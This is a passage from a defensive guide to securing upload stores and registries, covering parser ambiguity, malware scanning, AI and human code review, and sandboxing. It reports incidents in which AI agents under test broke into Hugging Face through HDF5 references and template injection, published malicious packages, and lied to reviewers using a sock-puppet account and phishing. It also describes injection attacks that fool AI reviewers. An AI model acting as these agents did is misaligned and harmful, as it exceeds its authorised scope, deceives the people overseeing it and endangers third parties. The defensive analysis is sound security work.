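An uploaded JSON configuration file can give two values for the same setting. The JSON standard recommends unique names within an object but doesn't require parsers to reject duplicates, so some keep the first value and others the last. If the first value points to the counts and the last to the notes, a checker that keeps the first will inspect the counts, while a loader that keeps the last will open the notes, even though neither program has malfunctioned. This could happen by accident if an agent adds a new entry without removing the old one.

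ZIP archives, which many package formats use, have a similar weakness. An archive describes each file twice, once just before the file's contents and once in a directory at the end, and the two descriptions can differ. In August 2025 the Python Package Index announced stricter rules for archives after the discovery that uv, a popular program for installing Python packages, unpacked some of them differently from other installers. The index now rejects archives whose two descriptions don't match.

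Two parts of one program can also interpret the same request differently. As described earlier, agents replaced a trusted container image in OpenAI's package archive. According to OpenAI, the archive interpreted their request one way to decide where to save the image and another way to decide where to fetch it from.

Sassaman and colleagues point out that, for complex formats, no general method can prove that a store's parser agrees with those of its readers. It is more practical to reject anything ambiguous, such as a repeated setting or a mismatched directory, even when the store's own parser can handle it. The store can also give readers the fresh file that it wrote from the parsed values, which should contain no duplicates. Within the store, one parser should read the upload and pass the result to every other component, so that none of them has to interpret the original.

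### The Hugging Face dataset intrusion

On Hugging Face's hub, a program called a worker generates the dataset previews. It reads a dataset's configuration, loads the files listed there and returns the first rows. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks used the preview service to break into the hub, having inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks.

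According to the security company Elastic, the agents first tried to make a worker fetch data from the cloud metadata service, an internal address from which a machine in a data centre can obtain its own credentials. These attempts failed because Hugging Face's software checked web addresses against an allow-list and refused this one. The agents then looked for something useful on the worker itself.

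They found a way in through HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets. One of its features, external raw storage, allows a file to link to data stored in a separate file, so laboratories can avoid copying the huge raw files their instruments produce. On 11 July, an agent published a dataset that used this feature to link to files on the worker. The worker opened them and returned their contents as if they were rows of the dataset. One of the files contained the worker's settings, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

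The allow-list didn't prevent this because it covered only web addresses. The HDF5 reference was a location on the worker's own disk, so the worker opened it without making a web request that the software could check. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* both give this explanation. The rule should have applied to every kind of reference and allowed only those that led to a file within the same upload.

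Accounts differ on where the agents put the references to local files. Hatagale and noze, both summarising Hugging Face's timeline, say that they were in the dataset's configuration. Heber (2026), executive director of the HDF Group, which maintains the format, says in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* that they were inside valid HDF5 files. OpenAI also describes a specially constructed dataset file. Heber's and OpenAI's version is more likely, since external storage is a feature of HDF5 files. If the references were inside the files, a store that checked only the configuration would have missed them.

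Up to this point the agents had read files but had not run any code on Hugging Face's machines. Later the same day they ran code there through a different part of the loader. A dataset can include a descriptor that tells the loader where to find each piece of a file, partly by giving its offset, the number of bytes to skip before the piece begins. The loader passed text from this descriptor to Jinja2, a template system, which evaluated any expression in the text. This was the same mistake as in the O'Brien example, but with a template system instead of a database. Hatagale reports that the agents put their expression in the offset field. An offset is a whole number, so the loader could have rejected anything else without a check specific to templates.

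One agent first established that the template could run a command, but didn't run one. Soon afterwards an agent ran a command. The agents then used the flaw to install a small program on the workers. Every five seconds, the program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands, and it uploaded the results to the same dataset. OpenAI counts 41 production workers on which the agents ran code. The eleven nodes that Hatagale mentions are the underlying machines, which the agents later gained full control of.

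Checks on form would have done little to stop the dataset that carried the commands, because it contained a correctly formatted JSON file, which is a normal thing to upload. A strict allow-list of formats might have worked better against another upload, a private 16 MB archive that an agent encrypted, split into five parts and placed in a public dataset. Encrypted data looks like random bytes, which fit no ordinary table format. But an agent could get around the allow-list by writing the same bytes as text in a table column.

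The agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

### Two accounts of how the agents got in

Hugging Face published its first disclosure on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The company said a malicious dataset had abused "two code-execution paths", a loader that ran remote code and a template in a dataset's configuration. On 27 July it published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to that account's summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, the first route was an HDF5 read that returned local files, and only the second ran code.

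The later account is more reliable on this point. Both accounts drew on logs of the agents' actions, but Hugging Face wrote the first within days of the intrusion and had eleven more days to study the evidence before publishing the second. Heber independently says that HDF5 ran no code supplied by the attacker, and OpenAI says that the agent that read the files didn't execute any operating-system commands. The two accounts agree about the template and both place the weakness in the software that loads datasets, so the first seems to have identified the right component but misdescribed one of its flaws.

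An owner who read only the first disclosure might search their own software for places where an upload can run code, and find none. The software could still expose its passwords to anyone who uploads a file with the right reference. The usual distinction between formats that run code and formats that hold data would not have helped either, because HDF5 is classed as a format that holds data.

The first disclosure left open what the agents took from customers, but the later account also settles this. According to the summary that Schneier on Security quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the hacking tasks and their solutions.

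### The repairs

By the time of its first disclosure, Hugging Face had closed the routes the agents used to get in. Heber says the company changed how its own software handles references in HDF5 files, without updating the HDF5 library. The company also rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. According to the news site Forkast, it blocked workers from reaching the metadata service. This block matters because the allow-list that had stopped the earlier attempts applied to the dataset loader, and an agent that can run its own code on a worker doesn't need the loader to make a web request.

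OpenAI reports that one of the agents also used HDF5 in another way, to make a worker return a small part of its memory. The software had read past the end of the data it was supposed to use, a flaw that checks on references wouldn't fix. The remedy for such a bug is to correct the faulty code and, until someone finds it, to keep secrets away from the program that opens uploads.

| What the upload contained | What happened | What the store should require |
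|---|---|---|
| A web address for the metadata service | The allow-list blocked it | Addresses from the allow-list only, with a block on the network as well |
| An HDF5 reference to a local file | The worker returned the file's contents | No references to anything outside the upload |
| A template in a field for a number | The worker ran the agents' code | A whole number, which the loader never evaluates |
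| HDF5 data that triggered a memory bug | The worker returned part of its memory | Corrected software, running where it can reach no secrets |

Heber recommends that any service which accepts HDF5 files from strangers reject four features unless it needs them: external storage, links to other files, datasets assembled from several files, and plugins that the software loads while reading. A program that inspects uploads should list these dependencies without opening them, since opening them caused the harm. He also wants HDF5 to have an official mode for untrusted files that turns off all access to outside resources by default. Each store would then not have to discover the risky features for itself.

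An owner can test for both main flaws safely. Hatagale suggests putting a simple sum into a field as a template expression and checking that the text comes back unchanged instead of as the answer. For references, the owner can upload an HDF5 file that refers to a harmless file placed on the worker for the test, and confirm that the store rejects the upload. Both tests are worth repeating whenever the loading software changes, because a new version may bring back a feature the owner had switched off.

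Rejecting external storage will inconvenience some honest researchers. A laboratory that keeps its measurements in separate raw files will have to copy them into a single HDF5 file before uploading, which could take hours for a large dataset. But the researchers would have had to include the data anyway, because a reference to a file on their own computer wouldn't work on the hub.

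## Looking for hostile code by scanning and review

A Python library can have a valid archive, correct metadata and a sensible size, and still copy its users' passwords to a stranger's server. Checks of those properties won't catch it, so the store's operators have to find out what the code would do when run.

The store can compare uploaded code with known hostile code, analyse what the uploaded code can do, or have a language model or a person read it. Each method misses things that another might catch.

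### Comparing uploads with known hostile code

A signature is a description of hostile code that someone has already found. The narrowest kind is a file's digest. After removing a hostile package, a registry can keep its digest and refuse the same file when another account uploads it. Two different files practically never share a digest, so this check raises almost no false alarms. But changing a single character in the file produces a new digest, so the altered copy passes the check.

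A pattern is a looser signature. It might match any text that mentions the usual location of a password file. This catches variants of an attack, but it also flags a security guide that warns about that file.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGate*, measured both effects using agent skills. A skill is a file of written instructions, often with scripts, that someone installs so a coding agent can do a particular job. They tested 1,500 harmless skills from public repositories and 150 hostile ones written for the test. A set of 530 patterns matched 135 of the hostile skills (90 per cent), but also 406 of the harmless ones (27 per cent).

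Package registries have also had trouble with false positives. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2023), in *Bad Snakes*, tested three scanners for Python packages and found false positive rates between 15 and 97 per cent. Registry administrators told them that even 0.1 per cent would be too high, because people release so many packages.

Signatures are less useful against AI agents, which can rewrite a hostile program in minutes without changing its effect. They are still worth having because they take little compute, they stop unaltered copies of known hostile code, and the store can apply new ones to old uploads. If a researcher reports a hostile package in March, the store can search everything it has accepted since January for the same code.

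### Working out what code could do

Static analysis examines a program without running it. The analyser parses the code and lists the operations the program can perform, such as reading files, starting other programs or opening network connections. A more thorough analyser also follows data through the program to check whether the contents of a private file could be sent over the network.

Comparing a new version with earlier ones can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. Suppose version 1.4 of the bird survey's charting library reads tables and draws charts, and version 1.5 also contacts a server during installation. The analyser has no signature for this attack, but it can report that the new version does something no earlier version did, so a person can look into why a charting library needs the network.

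Hostile code is hard to identify by what it does because harmless programs do the same things. Installers download components, and backup programs read private files and send them elsewhere. Static analysis can show that a file could reach a server, but not whether the user wanted it to, because that depends on facts outside the code.

A hostile writer can also hide operations from the analyser. A program can assemble the name of a function from pieces while it runs, so that the name never appears in the code. It can also download its harmful part later, so that the analysed code contains only the instruction to download it.

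Scanners for pickle files, the model format that can call functions while loading, use a simple form of static analysis. They check the functions a file refers to against a list of dangerous ones. Kellas and colleagues, who built the restricted loader PickleBall, found that existing scanners missed some models already known to be malicious.

A scanner can also miss hostile code because the file is damaged, whatever functions are on its list. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two hostile models on Hugging Face that the hub's pickle scanner hadn't flagged. The files were damaged partway through. Python carries out a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so it ran the hostile ones before reaching the damage. The scanner was designed for intact files and stopped with an error. A store should treat any scanner error as a failed check and keep the file in quarantine.

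Scanners are also targets, because they handle every hostile file that arrives. According to the AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5*, a page of incident summaries, a hostile Python package that Claude published during a security test was available for about an hour and reportedly ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. The package reportedly took credentials from the scanner, and Claude then used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. A scanner that only reads code is at less risk than one that installs it, but neither should hold credentials for other systems.

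### Language models as reviewers

A language model can compare an upload's stated purpose with what its code does. If a skill is described as a spreadsheet tool but one of its scripts reads the user's login keys, the model can detect the mismatch without a rule written specifically for spreadsheet tools.

SkillGate first checks a skill against a set of patterns. If none match, it accepts the skill without running a model, which happened with about two-thirds of the files. For the rest, it extracts up to 20 excerpts around the matches, each with 500 characters of context on either side, and sends them to a small OpenAI model. The model labels the skill safe, suspicious or malicious and gives a confidence score. The whole process took 0.8 seconds per file on average.

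Yang and colleagues compared this with several alternatives on the same 1,650 skills, including ClawVet, an existing tool with 54 patterns, and SkillScanner, a Cisco scanner that can also consult a model.

| Method | Hostile skills found, of 150 | Harmless skills flagged, of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| ClawVet | 134 | 756 |
| SkillScanner, medium severity and above | 71 | 261 |
| SkillScanner with a model | 27 | 11 |
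| SkillGate's patterns alone | 135 | 406 |
| A model reading whole files | about 121 | about 26 |
| SkillGate | about 115 | about 17 |

Adding the model to the patterns removed 389 false alarms but also dropped about 20 hostile skills that the patterns had caught. The same model found about 121 hostile skills with a prompt written for the job, but helped find only 27 inside SkillScanner, where a cautious severity rule overrode it.

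SkillGate can miss hostile skills at either of its two stages. Fifteen matched no pattern in the first stage, so they were never passed to the model. The model reads only excerpts, so it can also miss harmful text elsewhere in a file, which may be why reading whole files caught a few more. Some of the missed skills had content hidden in invisible characters or behind arithmetic.

The model's verdicts also varied between runs. SkillGate flagged 7, 24 and 20 harmless skills in three runs on the same files, although the service behind the model may have changed during the three weeks of testing. An attacker can exploit this variation if the store allows a rejected file to be resubmitted until it passes. The store can prevent this by recording each verdict with the file's digest and reusing that verdict if the same file is submitted again.

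That won't stop an attacker who makes small changes between attempts. Suppose each altered version had an independent 77 per cent chance of being caught. An agent that submitted five versions would then get at least one through about 73 per cent of the time. In practice, attempts are not independent, and some attacks would fail every time. But Yang and colleagues published SkillGate's code and patterns, so an attacker can practise on a private copy and submit only the version that passes. In their tests, they assumed that the attacker doesn't know the scanner is there.

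An attacker can also get past a reviewer by splitting an attack across several uploads that each look ordinary when examined alone. For example, one package might write an address into a settings file, and another might send data to whatever address it finds there.

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested this problem with messages to AI agents. One detector judged each session separately, and another read the full log of all sessions. Both lost roughly half their ability to find attacks when the scenarios were rewritten so that each session looked harmless on its own. Only a detector that kept the 50 most suspicious fragments and examined them together held up. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set and models from one company, and it used messages instead of files. Azarafrooz also works for a vendor in the field. Still, the result suggests that giving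 a model a store's entire upload history would work poorly. It is probably better to scan a package together with the packages it depends on, and to group recent suspicious uploads by operator.

### 77 finds and 1,130 false alarms

SkillGate found 76.9 per cent of the hostile skills (its recall), and 87.5 per cent of the skills it flagged were hostile (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.817. These are good results for a set in which only 9.1 per cent of the files are hostile.

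Most stores probably contain a much smaller share of hostile uploads. Suppose a store receives 100,000 uploads, of which 100 are hostile, and the scanner's error rates stay the same. The scanner would find 77 of the hostile uploads and wrongly flag about 1,130 of the 99,900 harmless ones (1.13 per cent).

| | Test set | Store |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 1,650 | 100,000 |
| Hostile uploads | 150 | 100 |
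| Hostile uploads found | 115 | 77 |
| Hostile uploads missed | 35 | 23 |
| False alarms | 17 | 1,130 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 87% | 6% |
| F1 score | 0.82 | 0.12 |

The scanner is no worse in the store than in the test. It simply has far more harmless uploads to be wrong about. The general formula is:

correct share of flags = (hostile uploads × recall) ÷ (hostile uploads × recall + harmless uploads × false positive rate)

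Checking all 1,207 flagged uploads at ten minutes each would take one person about 200 hours, or five working weeks. About 15 out of every 16 would be harmless, and a reviewer who has just dismissed fifteen in a row may not check the next one carefully. For half the flags to be correct, the scanner would have to flag fewer than one in 1,300 harmless uploads, which is close to the limit that the registry administrators in *Bad Snakes* wanted.

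The estimate of 1,130 false alarms is uncertain. The best of SkillGate's three runs implies about 470 and the worst about 1,600. The store's harmless uploads may also differ from those in the test. Most of SkillGate's false alarms came from encoded data in code examples and documentation, so a store full of technical manuals might get more.

Changing the scanner's threshold doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues found that a lower confidence threshold would raise recall to 82.4 per cent and the false positive rate to 1.33 per cent. In the imaginary store, that would catch five or six more hostile uploads and add 200 false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed upload could do. It may be worthwhile for a package that runs on thousands of machines, but probably not for a private dataset with three readers.

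A store can use severity to sort the flags, blocking only severe cases and quarantining the rest. Only about 3 of the 17 false alarms in the test were severe enough to block outright, so this policy would wrongly block about 200 uploads. Someone would still have to review the quarantined uploads, or honest writers would be left waiting.

Some stores have a much larger share of hostile uploads than this example. Yang and colleagues cite reports from February 2026 that ClawHub, a registry of agent skills, contained 1,184 malicious packages, roughly a fifth of those listed. At that share, about 94 per cent of SkillGate's flags would be correct. An owner therefore needs to estimate what share of uploads is hostile before deciding what to do with a flag, and can do so by having people thoroughly examine a random sample.

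### Why no scanner can be right about every program

Better scanners can reduce these errors, but no scanner can eliminate them for all programs. Fred Cohen, who published an early study of computer viruses in 1984, gave a short argument for this.

No detector can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus, meaning a program that spreads copies of itself. Given any detector, a programmer can write a program, P, that contains the detector and runs it on P's own code. If the detector classes P as a virus, P stops without doing anything. If it classes P as harmless, P spreads, so the detector is wrong about P in both cases.

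The problem extends beyond odd programs like P. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what programs do, not how they are written. No general method can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property.

The proof relies on Turing's result that no method can decide, for every program, whether that program ever stops. Suppose the property is "deletes the reader's files". For any calculation A that deletes nothing itself, a programmer can build a second program that runs A and then deletes the files. The second program deletes the files only if A stops. A perfect detector of file deletion would therefore decide whether A stops, for every possible A, which is impossible.

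Neither argument gives an error rate. A scanner could in principle be right about every upload a store receives and still be wrong about programs that nobody sends. Real computers also have limited memory, unlike the idealised machines in the theorems, although they have far too many possible states to check one by one. The practical conclusion is only that a scanner that has to label every possible program "hostile" or "harmless" will be wrong about some of them.

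### Admitting only code that a checker can prove safe

A checker can avoid that limit by allowing a third result, "not proved". It accepts a program only if it can prove that the program obeys a stated rule, and rejects everything else, including safe programs that it can't prove safe. If the checker works correctly, it never accepts a program that breaks the rule.

The Linux operating system has a feature called eBPF that lets people load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A faulty program there could crash the machine or expose secret data, so a component called the verifier checks each program before it runs. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the values each variable could have.

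Suppose a program reads one entry from a list of ten, at a position received from outside. If any path reaches this step without checking that the position is within the list, the verifier rejects the program. The author may know that the position is always within the list because of how another program calculates it. The verifier lacks that information, so the author has to add a test that will never fail. The verifier also rejects programs that it can't show will finish, and it stops after analysing a million instructions.

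In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, the writer uploads a program with a formal proof that the program obeys the store's rule. Finding a proof can be difficult, but checking it is mechanical, since the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The store doesn't need to trust the writer. This suits AI agents, because an agent can spend hours searching for a proof, and the check fails if the agent makes a mistake or cheats.

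A data store could use this approach for small pieces of code with a narrow purpose. For example, a dataset hub might let writers attach a rule that converts grams to ounces, written in a language with arithmetic but no loops, files or network access. The checker then only has to confirm that the rule uses permitted operations. A researcher whose conversion needs values from a separate table couldn't write it in this language.

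Requiring formal proofs for general software is currently impractical. Most packages have none, so a public registry that required them would be almost empty. Even PickleBall's much more limited checks on model files rejected a fifth of the harmless files.

A proof also covers only the rule that someone wrote down. A program that stays within its memory and finishes on time can still give the wrong answer or leak data it is allowed to read. The checker can have bugs too. In 2020 and 2021, researchers found that the eBPF verifier analyzed some numbers incorrectly, which let approved programs write outside their own memory. By default, many versions of Linux now let only privileged users load eBPF programs.

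### When a reviewer approves code it hasn't read

Most software comes without a proof, so stores and software projects rely on reviewers. More and more of these reviewers are AI agents, which fetch a proposed change, read it, and approve or reject it.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, got three AI reviewing agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to approve hostile changes without reading the code. A reviewing agent normally reads the contributor's description of a change and then fetches the code. It keeps a record of what it has fetched, and the model receives that record and the description as one stream of text. The researchers wrote a description that imitated an entry in the record. The model treated the imitation as evidence that it had already fetched the code and that the code was harmless,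 so it approved the change without opening the real files.

The description contained no instructions for the agent, so defences that look for instructions helped little. In a broader test of agents with strong defences, attacks that smuggled in instructions succeeded at most 0.7 per cent of the time, while those that used false data of this kind succeeded up to 50 per cent.

By default, all three agents asked a person for confirmation before merging the change. But they displayed their reasons, which rested on the same mistake, so the person saw a convincing account of a review that hadn't happened. Choi and colleagues note that a developer who rechecked the change outside the agent could discover the attack, but would be doing the work the agent was supposed to save.

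A store can reduce this risk by tying each approval to the exact content that the reviewer received:

1. The store computes a digest of the proposed files.
2. A separate program, which the reviewing agent doesn't control, delivers those files to the reviewer and logs the digest.
3. The reviewer's approval applies only to that digest.
4. Before release, the store checks that the files still have the same digest and that the log shows their delivery to the reviewer.

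The store needs the delivery log because, if it only attached a digest to the approval, the misled agent could approve the digest of code it had never seen. With the log, the store would find no record of delivery and refuse the release.

The digest also protects against a writer who gets harmless code approved and then changes it. Any change cancels the approval, which can be irritating when someone only corrects a spelling mistake. The digest also has to cover the exact versions of any other packages the code will fetch, or a writer can change one of those packages without touching the approved files.

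None of this proves that the reviewer understood the files. A model can receive hostile code and still judge it safe because the description makes it sound harmless. To guard against this, the store could ask a model what the code does without showing it the description, then compare the answer with the description. Comments inside the code can also mislead the model, so the store could remove them from the review copy, though this would remove some useful explanations too.

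### How a student and a maintainer stopped an agent's code

In late July 2026 an AI agent tried to persuade human reviewers to accept hostile code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing whether agents could break into simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran the tests 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

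In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed a change containing hostile code to a real open-source project on GitHub. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent had noticed that a web domain in its test environment also appeared in a developer's email address. It wrongly concluded that infecting this developer's projects would give it control of a machine in the test.

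Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student from outside the project, noticed first. He was looking for projects to contribute to and posted a warning that the change contained malware. According to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a syndicated Reuters story, the agent replied that the change was harmless. It then created a second account, in the name of a German engineer, and used it to agree with the first and press the maintainer to accept the change. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly.

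SC Media reports that he ran the code in a sandbox and used Claude to help evaluate it, and both confirmed his suspicion. Meanwhile, the agent altered the code and claimed that the hostile part was left over from private testing. The maintainer rejected the change for security reasons.

AISI found no evidence of real harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". One rejection also doesn't show how often reviewers catch hostile code. Demir found the change by chance and had the time and skill to investigate it, while thousands of small projects have a single maintainer and no outsider like him examining their changes.

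The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the task within its intended limits. The mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

The second account matters for any store that lets users comment on uploads, because two accounts that agree may belong to one operator, and an agent can write a detailed technical defence for each in seconds. A store should count approvals only from known reviewers and treat other comments as leads to check. It should give very little weight to a new account's assurance that the code is fine, but it should look into a new account's warning, since the evidence in it can be tested, as Demir's was.

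The agent also tried to get around the review. It sent the maintainer and another developer deceptive emails, some with hostile downloads, to try to steal GitHub credentials and merge the change itself. A store can guard against this by requiring a second person's approval for important packages, so that one stolen account isn't enough to merge a change.

### When uploads outrun reviewers

Demir and the maintainer had one suspicious change to consider, but reviewers at companies that use AI heavily have many more, even when nobody is attacking them.

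*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The company nearly reached its goal after ten months. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and the changes that AI use added were larger. Automated reviewers covered more changes than people did, and the people who still reviewed changes were increasingly approving them without comment.

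Quality didn't obviously suffer, as He and colleagues found that the rates at which developers undid or later fixed changes stayed flat. This is some evidence that lighter human review, with automated help, can be good enough for ordinary mistakes. It is weaker evidence about hostile code, because developers undo a change only after noticing a problem, and hostile code is usually written to avoid notice. The company's contributors were also its own staff, whereas a public registry accepts uploads from strangers.

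In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that the size and number of AI-written changes strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews. One said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Some found it hard to decide how closely to read a change when they didn't know how its author had used AI.

Knowing that AI wrote a change seems to affect how people review it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, who ranked eight review activities by the time they spent on each. For AI-written changes, writing feedback fell an average of 0.81 places, perhaps because feedback is less rewarding when no person will learn from it. The ranks are relative, so this doesn't mean that reviewers spent less time overall.

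Before hiring more reviewers, a store's owner can make their work more manageable. The owner can refuse changes above a certain size and ask the writer to split them. A person might resent this, but it takes an agent little effort. The owner can also require each upload to state what changed and why, so reviewers can check the code against that description.

As with requests for approval, the owner should reserve human review mainly for the riskiest uploads, such as a new version of a popular package that adds code to run at installation. People should also review a few randomly chosen low-risk uploads, because otherwise a writer who learns which uploads nobody reads will put hostile code in those.

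The owner also has to decide what happens when the queue is full. If the store automatically releases uploads that haven't been reviewed within a week, an attacker with many agents can fill the queue with thousands of harmless changes and wait for a harmful one to be released. Unreviewed uploads should stay in quarantine, even though this delays honest writers too. If each operator's upload limit also covers unreviewed uploads, no single operator can cause most of that delay.

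## Opening uploads inside a sandbox

When reviewers can't tell what an upload does by reading it, they can run it and watch what happens. A store also has to open many uploads that nobody suspects. It reads a dataset to show a preview and decodes a photograph to make a smaller copy. A registry that builds ready-to-use programs from source code runs whatever build script the author supplied.

Any of these uploads may take control of the program that opens it. A sandbox confines the attacker to a place with nothing worth stealing and no way out, though it doesn't prevent the takeover. The store can also open fewer files. For example, it could ask authors to upload finished programs instead of building them itself, but then it would need another way to confirm that a program matches its published source code.

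### What a sandbox shares with its host

To use the disk or the network, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a bug in the kernel code that handles one of them may let a program take over the whole machine. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of that code an upload can reach.

The simplest sandbox is a separate process. The store's main service starts a second program to read the upload, under an account with few permissions. If the upload crashes this program, the main service keeps running. But the process shares the host's kernel, and usually its files and network connection too, so a flaw in the program exposes everything its account can reach. Linux can restrict a process to a short list of system calls, which works well for a converter that only reads one file and writes another. Starting a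 process takes around a millisecond, but each one uses memory. Google reported that memory use rose by 10 to 13 per cent when it gave each website its own process in Chrome in 2018.

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. A program inside it can't open the host's password file, because that file isn't in its view. However, all containers on a machine normally share one kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel bug from inside one container can reach the others. *An Updated Performance Comparison of Virtual Machines and Linux Containers* (Felter, Ferreira and colleagues, 2015) reports that containers caused almost no slowdown in computation or memory access, although network and disk access were slower under some settings.

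gVisor, which Google released in 2018, places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the upload and the host's kernel. It intercepts the upload's system calls and carries out most of the work itself, using a much smaller set of calls to the host. An attacker then usually needs one flaw in gVisor and another in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses.

Opening uploads inside a sandbox can be slow. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found in *The True Cost of Containing* that, in gVisor, simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long and opening a file outside the sandbox took 216 times as long. If opening a file normally takes 10 microseconds, a package installer that opens 5,000 files would take about 11 seconds to open them instead of a twentieth of a second. A converter that opens one large file would hardly be affected. gVisor's developers have since changed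 how it handles files, so the 2019 figure is probably too high for current versions.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. If an upload takes over that kernel, it controls only the virtual machine. To escape, the attacker needs a flaw in the software that simulates the hardware, in the part of the host's kernel that supports it, or in the processor. Firecracker, which Amazon built to run its customers' short programs, keeps these machines small by simulating only a few devices. Agache, Brooker and colleagues at Amazon reported in *Firecracker* (2020) that a machine started running its program within 125 milliseconds. The simulation added about 3 MB of memory per machine, compared with 131 MB for QEMU, a general-purpose alternative. Disk access was slow, at about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000.

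WebAssembly is an instruction format, originally for web browsers, that can confine a single component. A WebAssembly module gets one block of memory and can call only the functions that the surrounding program gives it, so it can't make system calls of its own. But it usually runs in the same process as that program, so a bug in the software that translates and runs the module could expose everything in the process. *Not So Fast* (Jangda, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that programs ran on average 45 per cent slower in Firefox and 55 per cent slower in Chrome than without WebAssembly.

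| Sandbox | Shared with the host | What a flaw could expose | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Kernel, and often files and network | A flaw in the file reader exposes all that its account can reach | 10–13% more memory in Chrome |
| Container | Kernel | A kernel flaw exposes the host and its other containers | Almost none for computation |
| gVisor | Kernel, through fewer system calls | Flaws in both gVisor and the host's kernel expose the host | System calls at least 2.2 times slower; opening outside files 216 times slower |
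| Firecracker | Processor and the software that simulates hardware | A flaw in that software exposes the host | Up to 125 ms to start; about 3 MB per machine; slower disk |
| WebAssembly | The surrounding program's process | A flaw in the software that runs the module exposes that process | 45–55% slower on average in browsers |

The measurements come from different years and tests, so they can't be used to rank the sandboxes by speed. But they show that starting a small virtual machine for every upload is practical. For 100,000 uploads a day, starting the machines would take about three and a half hours of total machine time, and the conversions would probably take much longer.

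WebAssembly is a good choice for a store's own converter, because the store has the source code and can compile it to WebAssembly. Firefox has used this method since 2021 to confine some of its font and spelling components. WebAssembly doesn't suit a registry that has to run strangers' Python packages, because many of them rely on a complete Linux system. A virtual machine is better for those packages.

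### One fresh environment per upload

A strong sandbox gives little protection if it contains a password. Whichever kind a store chooses, it can follow the same procedure:

1. Start a fresh environment from a clean copy. Nothing that an earlier upload left behind can then affect this one. To save time, the store can keep a few machines ready, provided it uses each only once.
2. Put the upload inside without any credentials. A controller, which is a separate program outside the sandbox, fetches the file with its own credential and copies it in. The sandbox then never holds secrets of the kind that Hugging Face's workers exposed.
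3. Block access to cloud identity services. The store should also give the machine no identity with permissions, so that a program which reaches the service anyway gets nothing useful.
4. Block all outbound connections. This includes requests that look up the address of a website, because a program can hide data in the name it looks up. If a build needs other packages, the controller copies in approved versions beforehand.
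5. Limit running time, memory, disk space and the number of processes. The controller enforces these limits from outside, where the upload can't switch them off.
6. Return results in a narrow fixed format. A preview of bird counts might consist of at most 100 rows, each with a date, a species code and a whole number.
7. Destroy the environment, whether or not the run succeeded.

A program with access to identity services may be able to request a new password even if it finds none stored. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) describes two malicious versions of a Microsoft package published on PyPI on 17 November 2026. Both versions copied stored passwords and keys, and also requested new tokens from cloud services. StepSecurity, one of the security companies that analysed them, cautioned that nobody had confirmed whether any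 service issued one. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request such tokens is "itself a credential". StepSecurity also warned that replacing stored passwords doesn't cancel tokens already issued.

The format must be fixed because an upload that takes control of the converter also controls its output. The main service should therefore check the result as strictly as a new upload. An image is a poor format for results that should contain only a few numbers, because it can hold a lot of other data. During the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agents gave a public screenshot service a page containing a script. The service's browser ran the script, which fetched data from other sites and wrote it into the page. The agents read the data from the screenshot. The browser should not have been able to connect to those other sites.

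Destroying the environment also destroys evidence. If a run looks suspicious, the controller can first save a copy of the disk for investigators and store it where no machine will run it.

The network ban interferes with some legitimate uploads. Many build scripts download components as they run, and these builds will fail unless the scripts' authors list the components in advance. The store could permit connections to a few approved addresses, but an approved site that accepts uploads can also receive stolen data. Hugging Face had this weakness, and the agents' program sent its results to a dataset on the hub itself.

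### What a run can reveal

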